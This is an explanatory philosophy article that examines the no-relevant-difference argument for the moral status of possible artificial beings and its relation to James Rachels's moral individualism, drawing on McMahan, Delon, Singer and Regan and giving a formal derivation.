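# Moral individualism and the claim that differences in moral status need a relevant difference

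## What is the no-relevant-difference argument?

The no-relevant-difference argument concludes that some possible artificial beings would deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings do. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza gave the argument its name and usual form in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). Its first premise is that if any being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must account for this. Its second premise is about artificial beings.

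People also rely on that idea outside philosophy. Someone who keeps a dog but eats pigs, and hears that pigs can suffer as dogs can, will usually look for another difference between the two animals or feel uneasy. The idea also follows from moral individualism, the view that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on the groups it belongs to. So the first premise matters to many people who aren't interested in machines.

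### Moral status

A being has moral status when its interests count morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Kicking a stray dog would hurt the dog, and that is a reason not to kick it even if nobody owns it and nobody is watching. The reason not to kick a parked bicycle is for the sake of its owner.

The difference does not always show in how people act. Kant thought that we should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead us to mistreat people. A person who followed him could be gentle with dogs while denying that dogs have any moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* makes the general point that reasons to treat a being *as if* it had a certain status, for the benefit of others, do not give it that status.

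Many philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees. Most people would think it much worse to kill a neighbour than to kill the neighbour's dog, and worse to kill the dog than to kill a fish. On one account of these degrees, the lower a being's status, the more easily other considerations outweigh the reason not to kill it. On another, a being's status determines which reasons apply at all, so it might be wrong to cause a chicken pain but not wrong to kill it. The highest degree is called full moral status, and all who have it have it equally. Kant and the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan recognised only one level, which a being either has or lacks. The argument's first premise makes sense whether or not moral status comes in degrees.

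Moral status is also different from ordinary, permissible favouritism. A mother has at least two reasons not to kill her child. One is agent-relative, meaning that it applies only to some agents, in this case to her because she is the mother. The other is agent-neutral, meaning that it applies to any moral agent, including intelligent Martians in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example. On the encyclopedia's account, moral status consists of agent-neutral reasons. A mother who feeds her own son before the boy next door is therefore not treating her son as having higher moral status, and her conduct is no counterexample to the claim that differences in status need a relevant difference.

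Even agent-neutral reasons can differ in strength without any difference in moral status. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human but not very bad for most animals. If they are right, anyone has a stronger reason to save a drowning woman than a drowning rabbit, even if the two have the same moral status, because the woman would lose more by dying.

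### The premises and the conclusion

With that in place, the argument runs:

- **Premise 1.** If A deserves a degree of moral consideration that B does not, some relevant difference between A and B grounds this.
- **Premise 2.** Some possible artificial intelligences do not differ from human beings in any such relevant respect.
- **Conclusion.** So some possible artificial intelligences deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

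Schwitzgebel and Garza use "artificial intelligence" to mean a being with both human-like general reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering.

In premise 1, grounding is the relation between a fact and the facts in virtue of which it holds. Suppose one cheque is valid and another is void because it has no signature. The cheques also differ in amount, date and ink colour, but only the missing signature grounds the difference in validity. Premise 1 also requires the difference between two beings to be *relevant*, meaning that it can justify a difference in moral status or treatment. Any two beings differ in countless ways, so the premise would be trivial if any difference were enough.

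Philosophers disagree about which differences are relevant. Some candidates are intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of what else exists; the usual example is the ability to feel pain. Others are relational properties, which a thing has through its connection to something else, such as being someone's child. Premise 1 is neutral between them, and Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that social relationships might count.

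The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Take any human being, Hana, and suppose that she deserves degree *d* of moral consideration, the degree that human beings in general deserve. By premise 2, there could be an artificial being, Y, with no relevant difference from Hana. If Y did not deserve *d*, then by premise 1 there would have to be a relevant difference between them. There is none, so Y deserves *d* as well.

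This proof relies on two assumptions that the premises leave unstated. First, premise 1 has to hold for possible beings as well as actual ones, since Y may never be built. A regularity that just happened to hold among actual beings would not be enough.

Second, the argument requires a standard degree of consideration that human beings in general deserve. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights*, acknowledges that the original framing implicitly assumes this. The assumption is natural if everyone past a certain threshold has the same status, but much less so if more of the relevant capacity always brings more status. Someone who doubts it can still apply the argument to one human being at a time, in a conditional form. If this person and that robot are alike in every morally relevant respect, and the person deserves rights, then the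 robot does too.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's wording of premise 1 adds another complication, because it begins with "moral consideration" and ends with "moral status", as though the two were the same. Yet they also argue that people who create an artificial being would owe it *more* than they owe to human strangers, much as parents owe more to their children. In the vocabulary above, this extra obligation is agent-relative and does not raise the creature's status. So it seems best to read "moral consideration" in premise 1 as the consideration that a being can claim from anyone.

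### Why the argument assumes so little

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue for artificial beings' rights without naming a basis for moral status. They claim only that whatever the basis is, some possible artificial being could share it with us. They wanted to avoid starting from a particular theory of moral status, which would lose much of their audience because people disagree about the basis. Followers of Kant point to rational capacities, utilitarians to the capacity for pleasure and pain, and others to human-like flourishing or social relations.

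The no-relevant-difference argument is modelled on a familiar kind of argument against racism and sexism. We can know that skin colour does not give people their moral status without settling what does. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, describe their argument as having two adjustable parameters, which the reader sets. The first is what grounds moral status, perhaps the capacity to suffer or the capacity for autonomous thought. The second is what sort of system would have whatever grounds it, which is a question for psychology and engineering. They expect both to remain highly uncertain for the foreseeable future, so an argument that required settling either could not be completed soon.

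Still, Schwitzgebel grants that the argument requires denying that human-like status depends on membership in the species *Homo sapiens* or on having a natural origin. This denial is needed to support premise 2. Someone who thinks that being human is what counts can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2, on the ground that every artificial being differs from us in the one respect that matters. Premise 1 alone rules out hardly any view about who has moral status, which makes it easy to accept but might also make one wonder how substantive it is.

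The argument also takes human beings as its standard. The authors call it "humanocentric" and defend this as a tactical choice, because the people they hope to persuade are more certain that human beings have rights than they are of any theory about why. For the same reason, they refer to "normal" human beings and set aside the dispute over so-called marginal cases, which concerns people whose cognitive capacities are undeveloped or severely impaired. They mention a weaker version that replaces "human beings" with "mammals", and they think the argument may need revising if the moral community ever broadens.

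Schwitzgebel has since expressed doubts about human priority. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, find it "suspiciously self-serving" to place human beings just above a threshold that gives them priority over every other animal, while denying that any engineered being could cross a further threshold and gain priority over them. One of the two is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve the priority it usually gets, while the other would rather revise the principles that lead to that conclusion. These doubts do not damage the 2015 argument, which requires only that human beings deserve some particular degree of consideration, not necessarily the highest.

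Finally, the conclusion is deliberately weak, since it concerns only possible beings. Someone can accept it and still think that no existing machine deserves any consideration, that nobody will ever build one that does, and that electronic computers are the wrong place to look for such beings.

### The Difference Test

Schwitzgebel and Garza draw from the argument a rule for moral disputes that they call the Difference Test. Someone who thinks one type of entity deserves greater moral consideration than another should be able to identify a relevant difference that justifies treating them differently. Anyone who cannot is open to "suspicions of chauvinism or bias".

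An earlier version of the argument took the form of such a challenge. Schwitzgebel (2015), in the January blog post *Two Arguments for AI (or Robot) Rights*, starts by assuming that normal human beings have rights and that bacteria and ordinary personal computers do not. Presumably some important difference explains this; for instance, bacteria and computers cannot feel pleasure or pain. Anyone who wants to deny rights to every possible artificial intelligence then has to find a difference that would exclude them all, and the other side can answer any proposed difference in two ways.

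One answer to a proposed difference is that it is irrelevant. Someone might point out that we make artificial beings for our own purposes. Schwitzgebel replies that parents have sometimes had children mainly for cheap farm labour, and those children still had rights. The other answer is that the difference is relevant but does not separate us from every artificial being. On some theories, for example, we owe moral consideration only to those who share an implicit social contract with us. That might exclude some artificial beings, but others, if they were enough like us in thought and values, could presumably enter the contract.

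The test is easy to confuse with premise 1, but it concerns what a person can say when challenged, while premise 1 concerns whether a relevant difference exists. A farmer may be sure that a calf matters more than a beetle but unable to say why, because he has never thought about it or is bad at explaining such things. There may still be an excellent reason. An articulate bigot, by contrast, will name a difference at once, but it may have nothing to do with moral status.

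Failing to name a relevant difference is evidence that none exists, and the strength of that evidence depends on who looked and for how long. It is strong when generations of clever, motivated people have tried to find a difference that would justify a hierarchy and found none that survives scrutiny, but very weak when one farmer can't put a difference into words.

The test also depends on premise 1. If that premise were false, two beings could differ in moral status with no relevant difference between them. Someone who ranked them correctly but could not name a difference would then have made no mistake, since there would be none to name. Suspecting her of bias merely because she cannot name one assumes that every correct ranking rests on a relevant difference. The test's success in particular cases, such as exposing racial prejudice, is therefore weaker support for premise 1 than it looks.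 It shows that those rankings rested on no relevant difference and were wrong, but it does not show that every such ranking must be wrong.

### One sentence in defence

Schwitzgebel and Garza support premise 1 in one sentence, saying that denying it "renders ethics implausibly arbitrary". They then answer four objections, all of which they say are challenges to premise 2.

The first objection is that artificial beings would necessarily lack something psychological that matters, such as consciousness, free will or insight. The second is that they could be copied and backed up, so destroying one would be less serious than killing a person. The third is that they would fall outside our species or our social contract. The fourth is that they would owe us their existence, so we could end it when we pleased. Each objector proposes a relevant difference, as premise 1 requires.

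Schwitzgebel and Garza's 2020 chapter follows the same pattern. They hope to have defeated the most plausible objections to premise 2, and they take this to create a default case that the whole argument is sound. That step is legitimate only if premise 1 is already secure.

Mazarian (2019), in *Critical Analysis of the “No Relevant Difference” Argument*, rejects the argument by attacking premise 2. He argues that we can conceive of a nonhuman being with human psychological properties, but that such a being is not really possible. He accepts premise 1, saying that no serious doubt about it is possible given the intuitive assumption that ethics is principled and not arbitrary, which is very nearly the authors' own sentence.

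The sentence may be enough, since some principles are so plain that a longer defence would only make them look weaker. But a critic might accept everything Schwitzgebel and Garza say about artificial beings and still maintain that two beings can differ in what we owe them without any further explanation. The four replies don't answer this critic, so the entire case depends on the word "arbitrary". People call something arbitrary when it has no explanation, when nobody could justify it to those it affects, when it depends on someone's mere will, or when it is inconsistent. Schwitzgebel and Garza do not say which they mean.

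## What is moral individualism?

The American philosopher James Rachels used the same idea to argue that animals have rights, nearly forty years before Schwitzgebel and Garza applied it to machines. He later gave the name "moral individualism" to the outlook behind his argument, a view about what can justify treating one individual differently from another. The view is easiest to understand through the method he used in that earlier work.

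### Rachels's method

In *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?*, Rachels (1976) starts with a right that we are confident humans have. He then asks whether any relevant difference between humans and animals would justify granting the right to us and denying it to them. If there is no such difference, the animals have the right too. When the right is puzzling, he first asks why we think people have it, and then whether the same reasons apply to an animal.

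The United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right not to be tortured. People have an interest in avoiding torture because they can feel pain, and so can rabbits, pigs and monkeys. A man can learn mathematics and a rabbit can't, but Rachels points out that this difference has nothing to do with torture, so the rabbit has the right too. The declaration also protects freedom of worship, which Rachels thinks is a right only humans have, because only they have religious beliefs and a capacity for worship. But people don't have even this right simply because they are human, and Rachels's reasoning would extend it to an ape that had religious beliefs and could worship.

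Rachels's third case is property. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held that a man who gathers acorns makes them his own by his labour. Squirrels also gather nuts, carry them home, store them and eat them. If Locke is right, Rachels says, the squirrel owns its nuts for the same reason the man does. This conclusion depends on Locke's theory. If property depended on agreements about who owns what, the same method would give the opposite answer, because squirrels cannot make such agreements.

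Whether a difference is relevant depends on the treatment. Mathematical ability is relevant to who should get a place on a mathematics course, but not to whether someone may be tortured. Moral individualism also allows different treatment for different animals. Rachels suggests that a lion may need complete freedom in its natural habitat to thrive, while a chicken may need only a large area to roam in, and most insects may have no interest in freedom.

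Rachels's main subject is liberty, and the dispute is about what the right to it is based on. One view, which goes back to Kant, is that freedom is especially important for human beings because only they can guide their actions by a sense of right and wrong. Rachels replies with experiments from 1964. Researchers at Northwestern University trained rhesus monkeys to get food by pulling either of two chains, then wired one chain to give another monkey a severe electric shock. In three series of tests, 6 of 8, 6 of 10 and 13 of 15 monkeys went hungry rather than get food by shocking the other monkey, and one of them pulled neither chain for 12 days.

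Rachels concludes that rhesus monkeys are capable of compassion, and that forcing a compassionate animal either to cause pain or to starve is objectionable for much the same reason as stopping a man from acting on his moral judgments. He concedes that the monkeys have no concept of right and wrong. A Kantian could reply that acting on such a concept is what gives human freedom its special importance. No experiment on monkeys could settle whether that is true, because experiments can show which characteristics an animal has but not which ones matter.

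Rachels says that unequal judgments are unacceptably arbitrary without a relevant difference. He also takes for granted that a difference in species, like a difference in race, is not enough in itself to justify them, a point he credits Peter Singer with making forcefully. The method needs this assumption because someone could otherwise follow every step, name species as the relevant difference, and conclude that rabbits have no right against torture.

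### The definition of 1990

Rachels named and defined the view in *Created from Animals* (1990), a book about what Darwin's theory implies for ethics. He wrote that we settle how we may treat an individual "not by considering his group memberships, but by considering his own particular characteristics". If we treat A differently from B, the justification has to lie in their individual characteristics. Membership in a preferred group, even humanity, does not justify the difference.

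In *Ethical Implications of Reflective Equilibrium*, Simpson (2024) reconstructs Rachels's argument as starting from the traditional doctrine of human dignity, the view that human life has an inherent worth that other life lacks. To justify this doctrine, its defenders would have to show that humans differ radically from other animals, and Darwin had argued that they do not. Other animals also reason, learn and help one another, and where humans do these things better, the difference is mostly one of degree. If abilities overlap in this way, the morally important ones do not begin at the boundary of our species. Rachels concludes that we have to look at individuals.

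Rachels applies this to a medical experiment in which researchers infect a chimpanzee with a disease, observe its progress, then kill the animal and study its remains. People commonly accept this experiment on a chimpanzee but would not accept it on a human. On Rachels's view, a defender of the experiment can't rest her case on the fact that chimpanzees are not human. She has to compare this chimpanzee with particular humans and name characteristics that are relevant to whether we may use one of them in this way and not the other.

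Darwin's theory undermines a common reason for ranking every human being above every other animal, which is that only humans have reason or a conscience. It does not prove moral individualism, because someone could accept all of the theory and still hold that being human matters morally, regardless of abilities.

The overlap also explains why an individualist will not accept averages as a justification. Suppose a fire brigade needs people who can carry an adult down a ladder. Men are stronger than women on average, but if Ruth can carry the weight and Tom can't, the average is no reason to hire Tom. Group membership may still be useful as evidence. A vet who meets an unfamiliar dog can assume that it feels pain, because dogs generally do. But the reason to give the dog an anaesthetic is that *this* dog would feel pain. If a rare condition made it insensitive to pain, the sensitivity of other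 dogs would be no reason to give it an anaesthetic.

Rachels's definition concerns how we may treat individuals and does not mention moral status. He later doubted that we need the notion. According to *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* (Delon 2015), Rachels suggested in a late essay that we could work out what treatment an individual's characteristics entitle it to without referring to status, though talk of status might be convenient in public policy. This fits the 1976 cases, in which different rights rested on different characteristics rather than on a single ranking.

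A being with moral status is one that we can wrong, so describing its status partly describes how we may treat it. But we can also treat people differently without ranking them morally, as when we give one person a place on a mathematics course and refuse another.

### McMahan on relations

McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, accepts moral individualism but asks what Rachels meant by "characteristics". A child's ability to feel pain is one of her characteristics. Being a particular person's child seems to be another, though it is a relational property. McMahan is unsure whether Rachels meant to exclude all relational properties or only group memberships.

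Simpson takes Rachels to reject relational moral status altogether. But the definition excludes only group memberships, and Rachels's squirrel example fits poorly with Simpson's stricter reading. The squirrel has a claim to the nuts because it gathered them, which is a relation between the squirrel and the nuts. An otherwise identical squirrel that had gathered nothing would have no claim to them. So in 1976, at least, Rachels allowed a relational property to affect how we may treat an individual, though he need not have thought that it affected the squirrel's moral status.

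In McMahan's version of moral individualism, some special relations, such as that between parent and child, give moral reasons, but only agent-relative ones. Moral status comes from what he calls status-conferring intrinsic properties, which give agent-neutral reasons. He imagines a genetic anomaly that makes a nonhuman animal self-conscious and autonomous. He thinks most people would recognise that this animal had a higher status than other animals, perhaps comparable to a human person's, even though it was not human.

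One of Simpson's examples helps to illustrate the difference between the two kinds of reason. Mary has raised Charlie, a Highland cow, since he was a newborn, and her brother, who owns him, could legally slaughter him. On McMahan's account, Mary's bond with Charlie might give her a reason to look after him that she doesn't have towards other cattle. Her brother might also have a reason to spare Charlie, but only for Mary's sake, since the slaughter would upset her. Neither reason raises Charlie's moral status. McMahan says much the same about imaginary Martians, who might have to give people's pets special treatment out of respect for the people, even though the pets' own status would be no higher.

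Simpson takes McMahan to hold that relations of this kind raise a being's moral status. That is hard to reconcile with McMahan's statement that only intrinsic properties can confer status and give rise to agent-neutral reasons. McMahan calls this claim foundational to the individualism he shares with Rachels, but he does not argue for it directly. He spends most of the paper criticising attempts to base a higher status on species membership or a shared human life.

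### Intrinsicalism

Delon, who rejects McMahan's foundational claim, named it "intrinsicalism". He describes moral individualism as a formal thesis, a requirement of impartiality between relevantly comparable individuals, and not as a list of what we owe to anyone. In his analysis it rests on three claims:

1. An individual's moral status is a consideration for every moral agent.
2. Moral status is agent-neutral.
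3. Extrinsic properties, meaning those that are not intrinsic, cannot be the basis of agent-neutral reasons.

If all three claims are true, relations can give only agent-relative reasons and so cannot ground moral status. The claims that moral status is a consideration for everyone and is agent-neutral come close to what most people mean by the term. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether extrinsic properties can give agent-neutral reasons.

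The squirrel example suggests that they sometimes can. If Locke and Rachels are right, the fact that the squirrel gathered the nuts gives everyone a reason to leave them alone, not only the squirrel's friends. McMahan could answer that he is speaking only of the reasons that make up moral status. The industrious squirrel owns more than the idle one but does not have a higher status. This answer seems fair, but Claim 3 would then be that extrinsic properties cannot give the reasons that make up moral status, which is almost exactly the conclusion it was meant to support. Delon complains that individualists never address the assumption that only intrinsic properties matter, and he seems to be right.

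The assumption has an understandable motive. Delon quotes the philosopher Lori Gruen, who observes that people have long used relational properties to exclude members of "out" groups. Popularity, usefulness to others and social prejudice are all extrinsic, and all are poor reasons for denying someone consideration. But as Delon says, the irrelevance of some relational properties doesn't imply that all of them are irrelevant.

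The word "intrinsic" can also make intrinsicalism look more obvious than it is. Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, uses "intrinsic value" for value that a thing has in its own right, rather than value derived from serving human welfare. A thing can have value in its own right because of its relations to other things. We might preserve the last surviving manuscript of a poem for its own sake, but care much less about it if there were a thousand others. Delon thinks rare species, monuments and works of art can likewise have value for their own sake partly because of their rarity or history. He grants that we owe nothing to the *Mona Lisa*, so such value is not enough for moral status. But the examples show that we can value something for its own sake partly for reasons other than its intrinsic properties.

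### Singer and Regan

Peter Singer and Tom Regan both fit Rachels's definition, although they disagree about which characteristics count. Singer thinks the capacity to suffer is decisive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, people outraged by "puppy mills", which breed dogs in bad conditions, often dismiss equally bad conditions on factory farms because the victims are "just animals". Singer would ask how much each puppy and each pig suffers, and would give equal suffering equal weight.

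For Regan the decisive characteristic is being the subject of a life. Roughly, such a being has beliefs, desires, memories and some sense of its own future, and its life can go well or badly for it. Regan held that these beings have "inherent value" and therefore rights. Rowlands explains in *Animal Rights* that an individual's inherent value depends only on its nature as the type of thing it is, not on whether anyone values it. "Type" here has to mean the sort of being an individual is because of its own capacities. It can't mean species, since Regan thought that many sorts of animals have inherent value.

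An animal that feels pain but has no memories, no desires beyond the moment and no sense of a future meets Singer's test but fails Regan's. Singer and Regan also disagree about how we may treat an animal that passes. Singer is a utilitarian, so he could in principle approve of a painful experiment on one animal if it prevented enough suffering in others. Regan thought this would violate the animal's rights. In practice, as Rowlands says, both views require us to give up animal farming and experiments on live animals.

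Moral individualism does not by itself favour animals. Delon's list of properties that might confer status includes some proposed by philosophers who tend to deny animals any direct moral standing, such as language and higher-order consciousness (roughly, awareness of one's own mental states). A philosopher who thinks that only beings with language count can be as much an individualist as Singer, provided she applies her test to each individual separately, so that a chimpanzee that mastered a language would pass.

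### Three claims that people run together

Delon introduces moral individualism as the view that only intrinsic properties matter to moral status. He then defines it in Rachels's words, which he credits to McMahan and which exclude only group memberships. It is an easy slip, because discussions of moral individualism often combine three claims:

- An individual's moral status depends on its own characteristics.
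- Membership in a group is irrelevant as such.
- Only intrinsic properties confer moral status.

A person can believe that status depends on an individual's own characteristics and still think that group membership matters. A duke might say that noble birth is one of his characteristics, and in an ordinary sense it is. In the same sense, being human is a characteristic of every human being. Rachels therefore had to exclude group memberships explicitly.

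Rachels could accept that some groups are made up of beings who matter. All beings that can feel pain form a group, for example, and each of them has a claim on us. But as McMahan explains, what matters in Rachels's view is each member's capacity to feel pain. Belonging to the group adds nothing, which is what it means to say that membership is irrelevant "as such".

Intrinsicalism does not follow from the irrelevance of groups. Delon mentions how differently people treat pet mice, laboratory mice and mice they regard as pests. Suppose that a pet mouse and a wild mouse are alike in every intrinsic respect. An intrinsicalist has to say that they have the same moral status. Someone else might reject every appeal to species, race and nation, yet hold that the pet has a stronger claim to everyone's protection because people have made it dependent on them. Dependence is a relational property,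 but it is not membership in a group. Delon defends roughly this view.

Intrinsicalism alone doesn't make species irrelevant to moral status. If being human meant having a certain kind of genome, which is an intrinsic property, an intrinsicalist could claim that the genome itself confers status. McMahan allows for this in principle when he says that species membership could guarantee a higher status only if the properties essential to it were themselves intrinsic and status-conferring. If being human is instead a matter of ancestry, it is a relational property, and intrinsicalism rules it out as a basis for moral status.

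Rachels's definition combines the claim about an individual's own characteristics with the claim about groups, and McMahan's version adds intrinsicalism. If Delon is right that dependence can affect moral status, McMahan's version is false, but Rachels's definition may still be correct. Showing that being human matters in its own right would refute both.

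## Why does moral individualism entail the first premise?

Moral individualism entails premise 1 because, if an individual's own characteristics determine its moral status, two individuals with the same characteristics have the same status. So when one individual deserves more consideration than another, their characteristics must differ, and that difference must explain why. This inference relies on two assumptions that are easy to miss, and it starts from a claim about moral status that Rachels's definition does not quite contain.

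### From treatment to status

Rachels defined individualism as a view about how we may treat an individual, whereas premise 1 is about the consideration a being deserves. He moved between the two without comment. Rachels (1993), in *Why Darwinians Should Support Equal Treatment for Other Great Apes*, credits Aristotle with the principle that we should treat individuals alike unless there is a relevant difference between them. Two paragraphs later he writes about differences that might justify "a difference in moral status". Crary (2010), in *Minding What Already Matters*, an attack on individualism, also describes the view both ways, first as a claim about the treatment creatures call for and then about the moral consideration they merit.

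A difference in how someone may treat two individuals does not prove that they differ in moral status. On McMahan's account, Mary may have to do more for Charlie, the cow she raised, than for other cattle, but her reason is agent-relative and Charlie's status is no higher than theirs.

But the derivation requires only the opposite step, from a difference in status to a difference in treatment. Moral status consists of agent-neutral reasons, so it affects what even a stranger may do. McMahan often uses Martians as the strangers. According to his "rough guide" to our duties to animals, which Delon quotes, we owe animals whatever morally sensitive Martians would owe to severely cognitively impaired people because of those people's intrinsic natures.

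With a Martian's help we can get from Rachels's definition to a claim about status:

1. Suppose that A has a higher moral status than B.
2. Then a Martian with no ties to A, to B or to anyone who cares about them has a stronger reason to protect A than to protect B, even when both would lose equally much. In some possible situation, therefore, he may do something to B that he may not do to A.
3. By Rachels's definition, some difference between the characteristics of A and B must justify this difference in treatment.
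4. Since the Martian has no ties and the stakes are equal, the characteristics in question must be ones that bear on moral status.

The second step would fail if two beings could differ in moral status without this ever affecting what anyone may do to them. But having moral status means being able to be wronged, so it is hard to see what such a difference would be.

Someone who shares Rachels's doubts about the notion of moral status can set aside the Martian example and consider one right at a time. Rachels thinks that great apes have a right to live freely but no right to higher education, because they can't read. Clams don't even have a right to live freely, because they can't act freely. For each right, one being can have it and another lack it only if they differ in the characteristics that matter for that right.

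### The derivation in symbols

Let *c*(x) be a complete list of the characteristics of x that bear on its moral status, and let *s*(x) be its status. Individualists hold that there is a rule, *f*, such that for every individual x:

*s*(x) = *f*(*c*(x))

Suppose that A and B differ in status, so that *s*(A) ≠ *s*(B). If *c*(A) and *c*(B) were the same list, *f* would have the same input for both and would therefore assign them the same status. So *c*(A) ≠ *c*(B).

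Suppose a simplified rule bases moral status on only two characteristics, the capacity to feel pain and the ability to plan ahead. A being that cannot feel pain has status 0, one that feels pain but cannot plan has status 1, and one that does both has status 2. If hens feel pain but can't plan, a hen has status 1. A chimpanzee that does both has status 2. Anyone who agrees that two chimpanzees both feel pain and plan ahead, but assigns 2 to one and 1 to the other, contradicts the rule.

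The list of characteristics must not include moral status itself. If it did, any two beings that differed in status would automatically differ in characteristics, and the equation would hold no matter what was right or wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza take the same precaution when they propose that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. They do not count a being's actual moral status among its social properties, because that would make their proposal trivially true.

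So far the proof shows only that the characteristics differ. Premise 1 also requires this difference to ground the difference in status, but a rule that connects two things doesn't guarantee that one grounds the other. For example, you can work out the sun's height in the sky from the height of a flagpole and the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the sun is at that height.

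Individualists supply what is missing when they say that an individual has its status *because of* its characteristics. The passage McMahan quotes from Rachels makes clear that individualism is a thesis about justification, and not merely about which characteristics accompany which statuses. On the toy rule, the chimpanzee has status 2 because it feels pain and can plan, and the hen has status 1 because it feels pain but cannot plan. The chimpanzee's ability to plan is therefore a relevant difference that grounds its higher status, as premise 1 requires.

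This proof would still work if *c*(x) included x's species, nationality or owner, so it does not depend on group memberships being irrelevant. Premise 1 therefore follows from a part of individualism that many of its opponents can accept.

### Two assumptions

The equation contains two assumptions. The first, completeness, is that an individual's characteristics alone determine its status. The second, uniformity, is that the same rule *f* applies to every individual.

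Moral individualism entails premise 1 only if it says that a being's characteristics completely determine its status. Suppose instead that they only narrow it down, so that anything that feels pain has a status somewhere between 1 and 2, but nothing determines where. Then two hens, Agnes and Beryl, could be alike in every way that could matter, and yet Agnes could have status 2 and Beryl status 1 for no reason. Someone who believed this could still say that status depends on individual characteristics, since a stone has no status, and that groups are irrelevant. But premise 1 would be false, because no relevant difference would ground the difference in the hens' status.

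The example works only because nothing else justifies the difference in status. If Agnes had the higher status because a family had adopted her, and adoption was not on the list of characteristics, completeness would fail but premise 1 would still hold, because adoption would be the relevant difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza mention a case that is harder to classify. A theist might hold that God gives human beings a higher status than artificial beings who are psychologically and socially identical to them. Whether this is compatible with premise 1 depends on whether God's decision could justify the difference. Schwitzgebel and Garza find the theist's claim hard to assess, but they suspect that a deity who distributed status this way would be morally deficient.

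Not every statement of individualism includes completeness. Crary first describes individualists as holding that a creature calls for specific forms of treatment "only insofar as" it has certain individual capacities. Strictly, this makes the capacities necessary for a claim but doesn't imply that they determine how strong the claim is. Agnes and Beryl could satisfy this description. Crary's second description comes closer to completeness, because it makes individual characteristics the grounds for *any* consideration a creature merits. Rachels wrote that an individual's characteristics determine how we may treat it, so it seems fair to attribute completeness to him.

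Now suppose that completeness holds but uniformity does not. Agnes and Beryl have the same capacity for pain, and this capacity fully accounts for each hen's status. But different rules apply to them, so the same capacity gives Agnes a status of 2 and Beryl a status of 1. In symbols, *s*(A) = *f*<sub>A</sub>(*c*(A)) and *s*(B) = *f*<sub>B</sub>(*c*(B)), so the hens can have identical characteristics and still differ in status. Each hen has her status because she feels pain to a certain degree, and that degree is the same for both, so again no relevant difference grounds the difference in their status.

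If group memberships don't matter, a rule can't change at the boundary of a species. But this isn't enough to secure uniformity, because a rule could still distinguish between Agnes and Beryl, who belong to all the same groups. Rachels covers such cases by appealing to consistency. In a sentence that McMahan quotes, Rachels says that if we object to treating a human in some way because the human has certain characteristics, and an animal also has them, we must object to treating the animal that way too. Delon makes uniformity part of the view from the start by calling individualism a requirement of impartiality.

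Uniformity is close to premise 1, so someone who doubts premise 1 will probably doubt uniformity too, and the derivation is unlikely to change her mind. It is more useful against an individualist who tries to reject premise 1, because it shows that she is already committed to it. Rachels reasoned in the opposite direction in *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?*, starting from the demand for a relevant difference.

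The two assumptions also help identify what people dislike about individualism. McMahan finds two inferences in Rachels. The first appeals to consistency to extend protection from humans to animals with the same characteristics. The second, which is less explicit, is that if we may treat an animal in a certain way because it lacks certain characteristics, then, other things being equal, we may treat a human who lacks them in the same way. McMahan writes that the second inference "is where almost everyone disagrees".

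The first inference requires little more than uniformity, but the second also requires completeness. This is because one sufficiently good reason can make a treatment wrong, whereas a treatment is permissible only if nothing rules it out. A human who lacks every characteristic on the list might still have a claim on us from some other source. Many who reject the second inference believe that membership in the human species is such a source. They can deny that individual characteristics settle status completely without denying premise 1.

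### Why the converse fails

Premise 1 does not entail moral individualism. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society that builds some of its members from raw materials as infants, so they have no human ancestors but are otherwise like everyone else. Suppose Odile is one of them and has the same capacities as Nadia, an ordinary woman. Suppose Piers believes human ancestry alone gives a being full moral status. He would rank four beings as follows.

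| Being | Can reason? | Can feel pain? | Human ancestry? | Status, according to Piers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | yes | yes | yes | full |
| Nadia's newborn son | no | yes | yes | full |
| Odile | yes | yes | no | lower |
| A dog | no | yes | no | lower |

Piers ranks Nadia and her son above Odile and the dog because Nadia and her son have human ancestry and the other two lack it. On his view, this difference in ancestry grounds every difference in status between them, so his ranking conforms to premise 1. But it conflicts with individualism, because Nadia and Odile differ in status even though they have the same characteristics apart from the ancestry that makes Nadia a member of our species. No single rule *f* could assign both "full" and "lower" to the same list of characteristics.

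Piers need not be right for his view to be a counterexample. If it is coherent, premise 1 could be true while individualism was false, so premise 1 does not entail individualism. Schwitzgebel and Garza think his view is badly mistaken, and that it would be cruel to demote someone like Odile on discovering where she came from. But they agree with Piers that a difference in status needs a relevant difference, and disagree with him about which differences are relevant.

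A relationship could take the place of ancestry. Delon supposes that only one relation, R, matters morally. If two beings have the same nonrelational properties but differ morally, they must then differ in R. If R is dependence on people, the pet mouse can have a higher status than its wild counterpart. This is consistent with premise 1 but violates McMahan's version of individualism.

Schwitzgebel and Garza do not commit themselves to individualism either. They think social properties such as parenthood, citizenship and membership in a particular community might bear directly on moral status, but they leave open which of these, if any, do. If belonging to a community did raise someone's status in its own right, Rachels's definition would be false, but premise 1 would be unaffected.

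Let *s*(x) be x's moral status and *r*(x) be everything about x that is relevant to it. Premise 1 implies that there is some rule, *g*, such that *s*(x) = *g*(*r*(x)) for every x. Individualists accept this and add that *r*(x) contains only x's own characteristics and no group memberships. Individualism therefore entails premise 1, but premise 1 could be true even if individualism were false. Someone who is 70 per cent confident in individualism ought to be at least 70 per cent confident in premise 1, and may reasonably be much more confident.

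### Different characteristics, equal status

Premise 1 also allows beings with different characteristics to have the same status, since it requires a relevant difference only when two beings differ in status. Nadia can reason and her newborn son cannot, but Piers gives them both full status without violating the premise. An individualist could also rank them equally, perhaps because she thinks only the capacity to feel pain matters.

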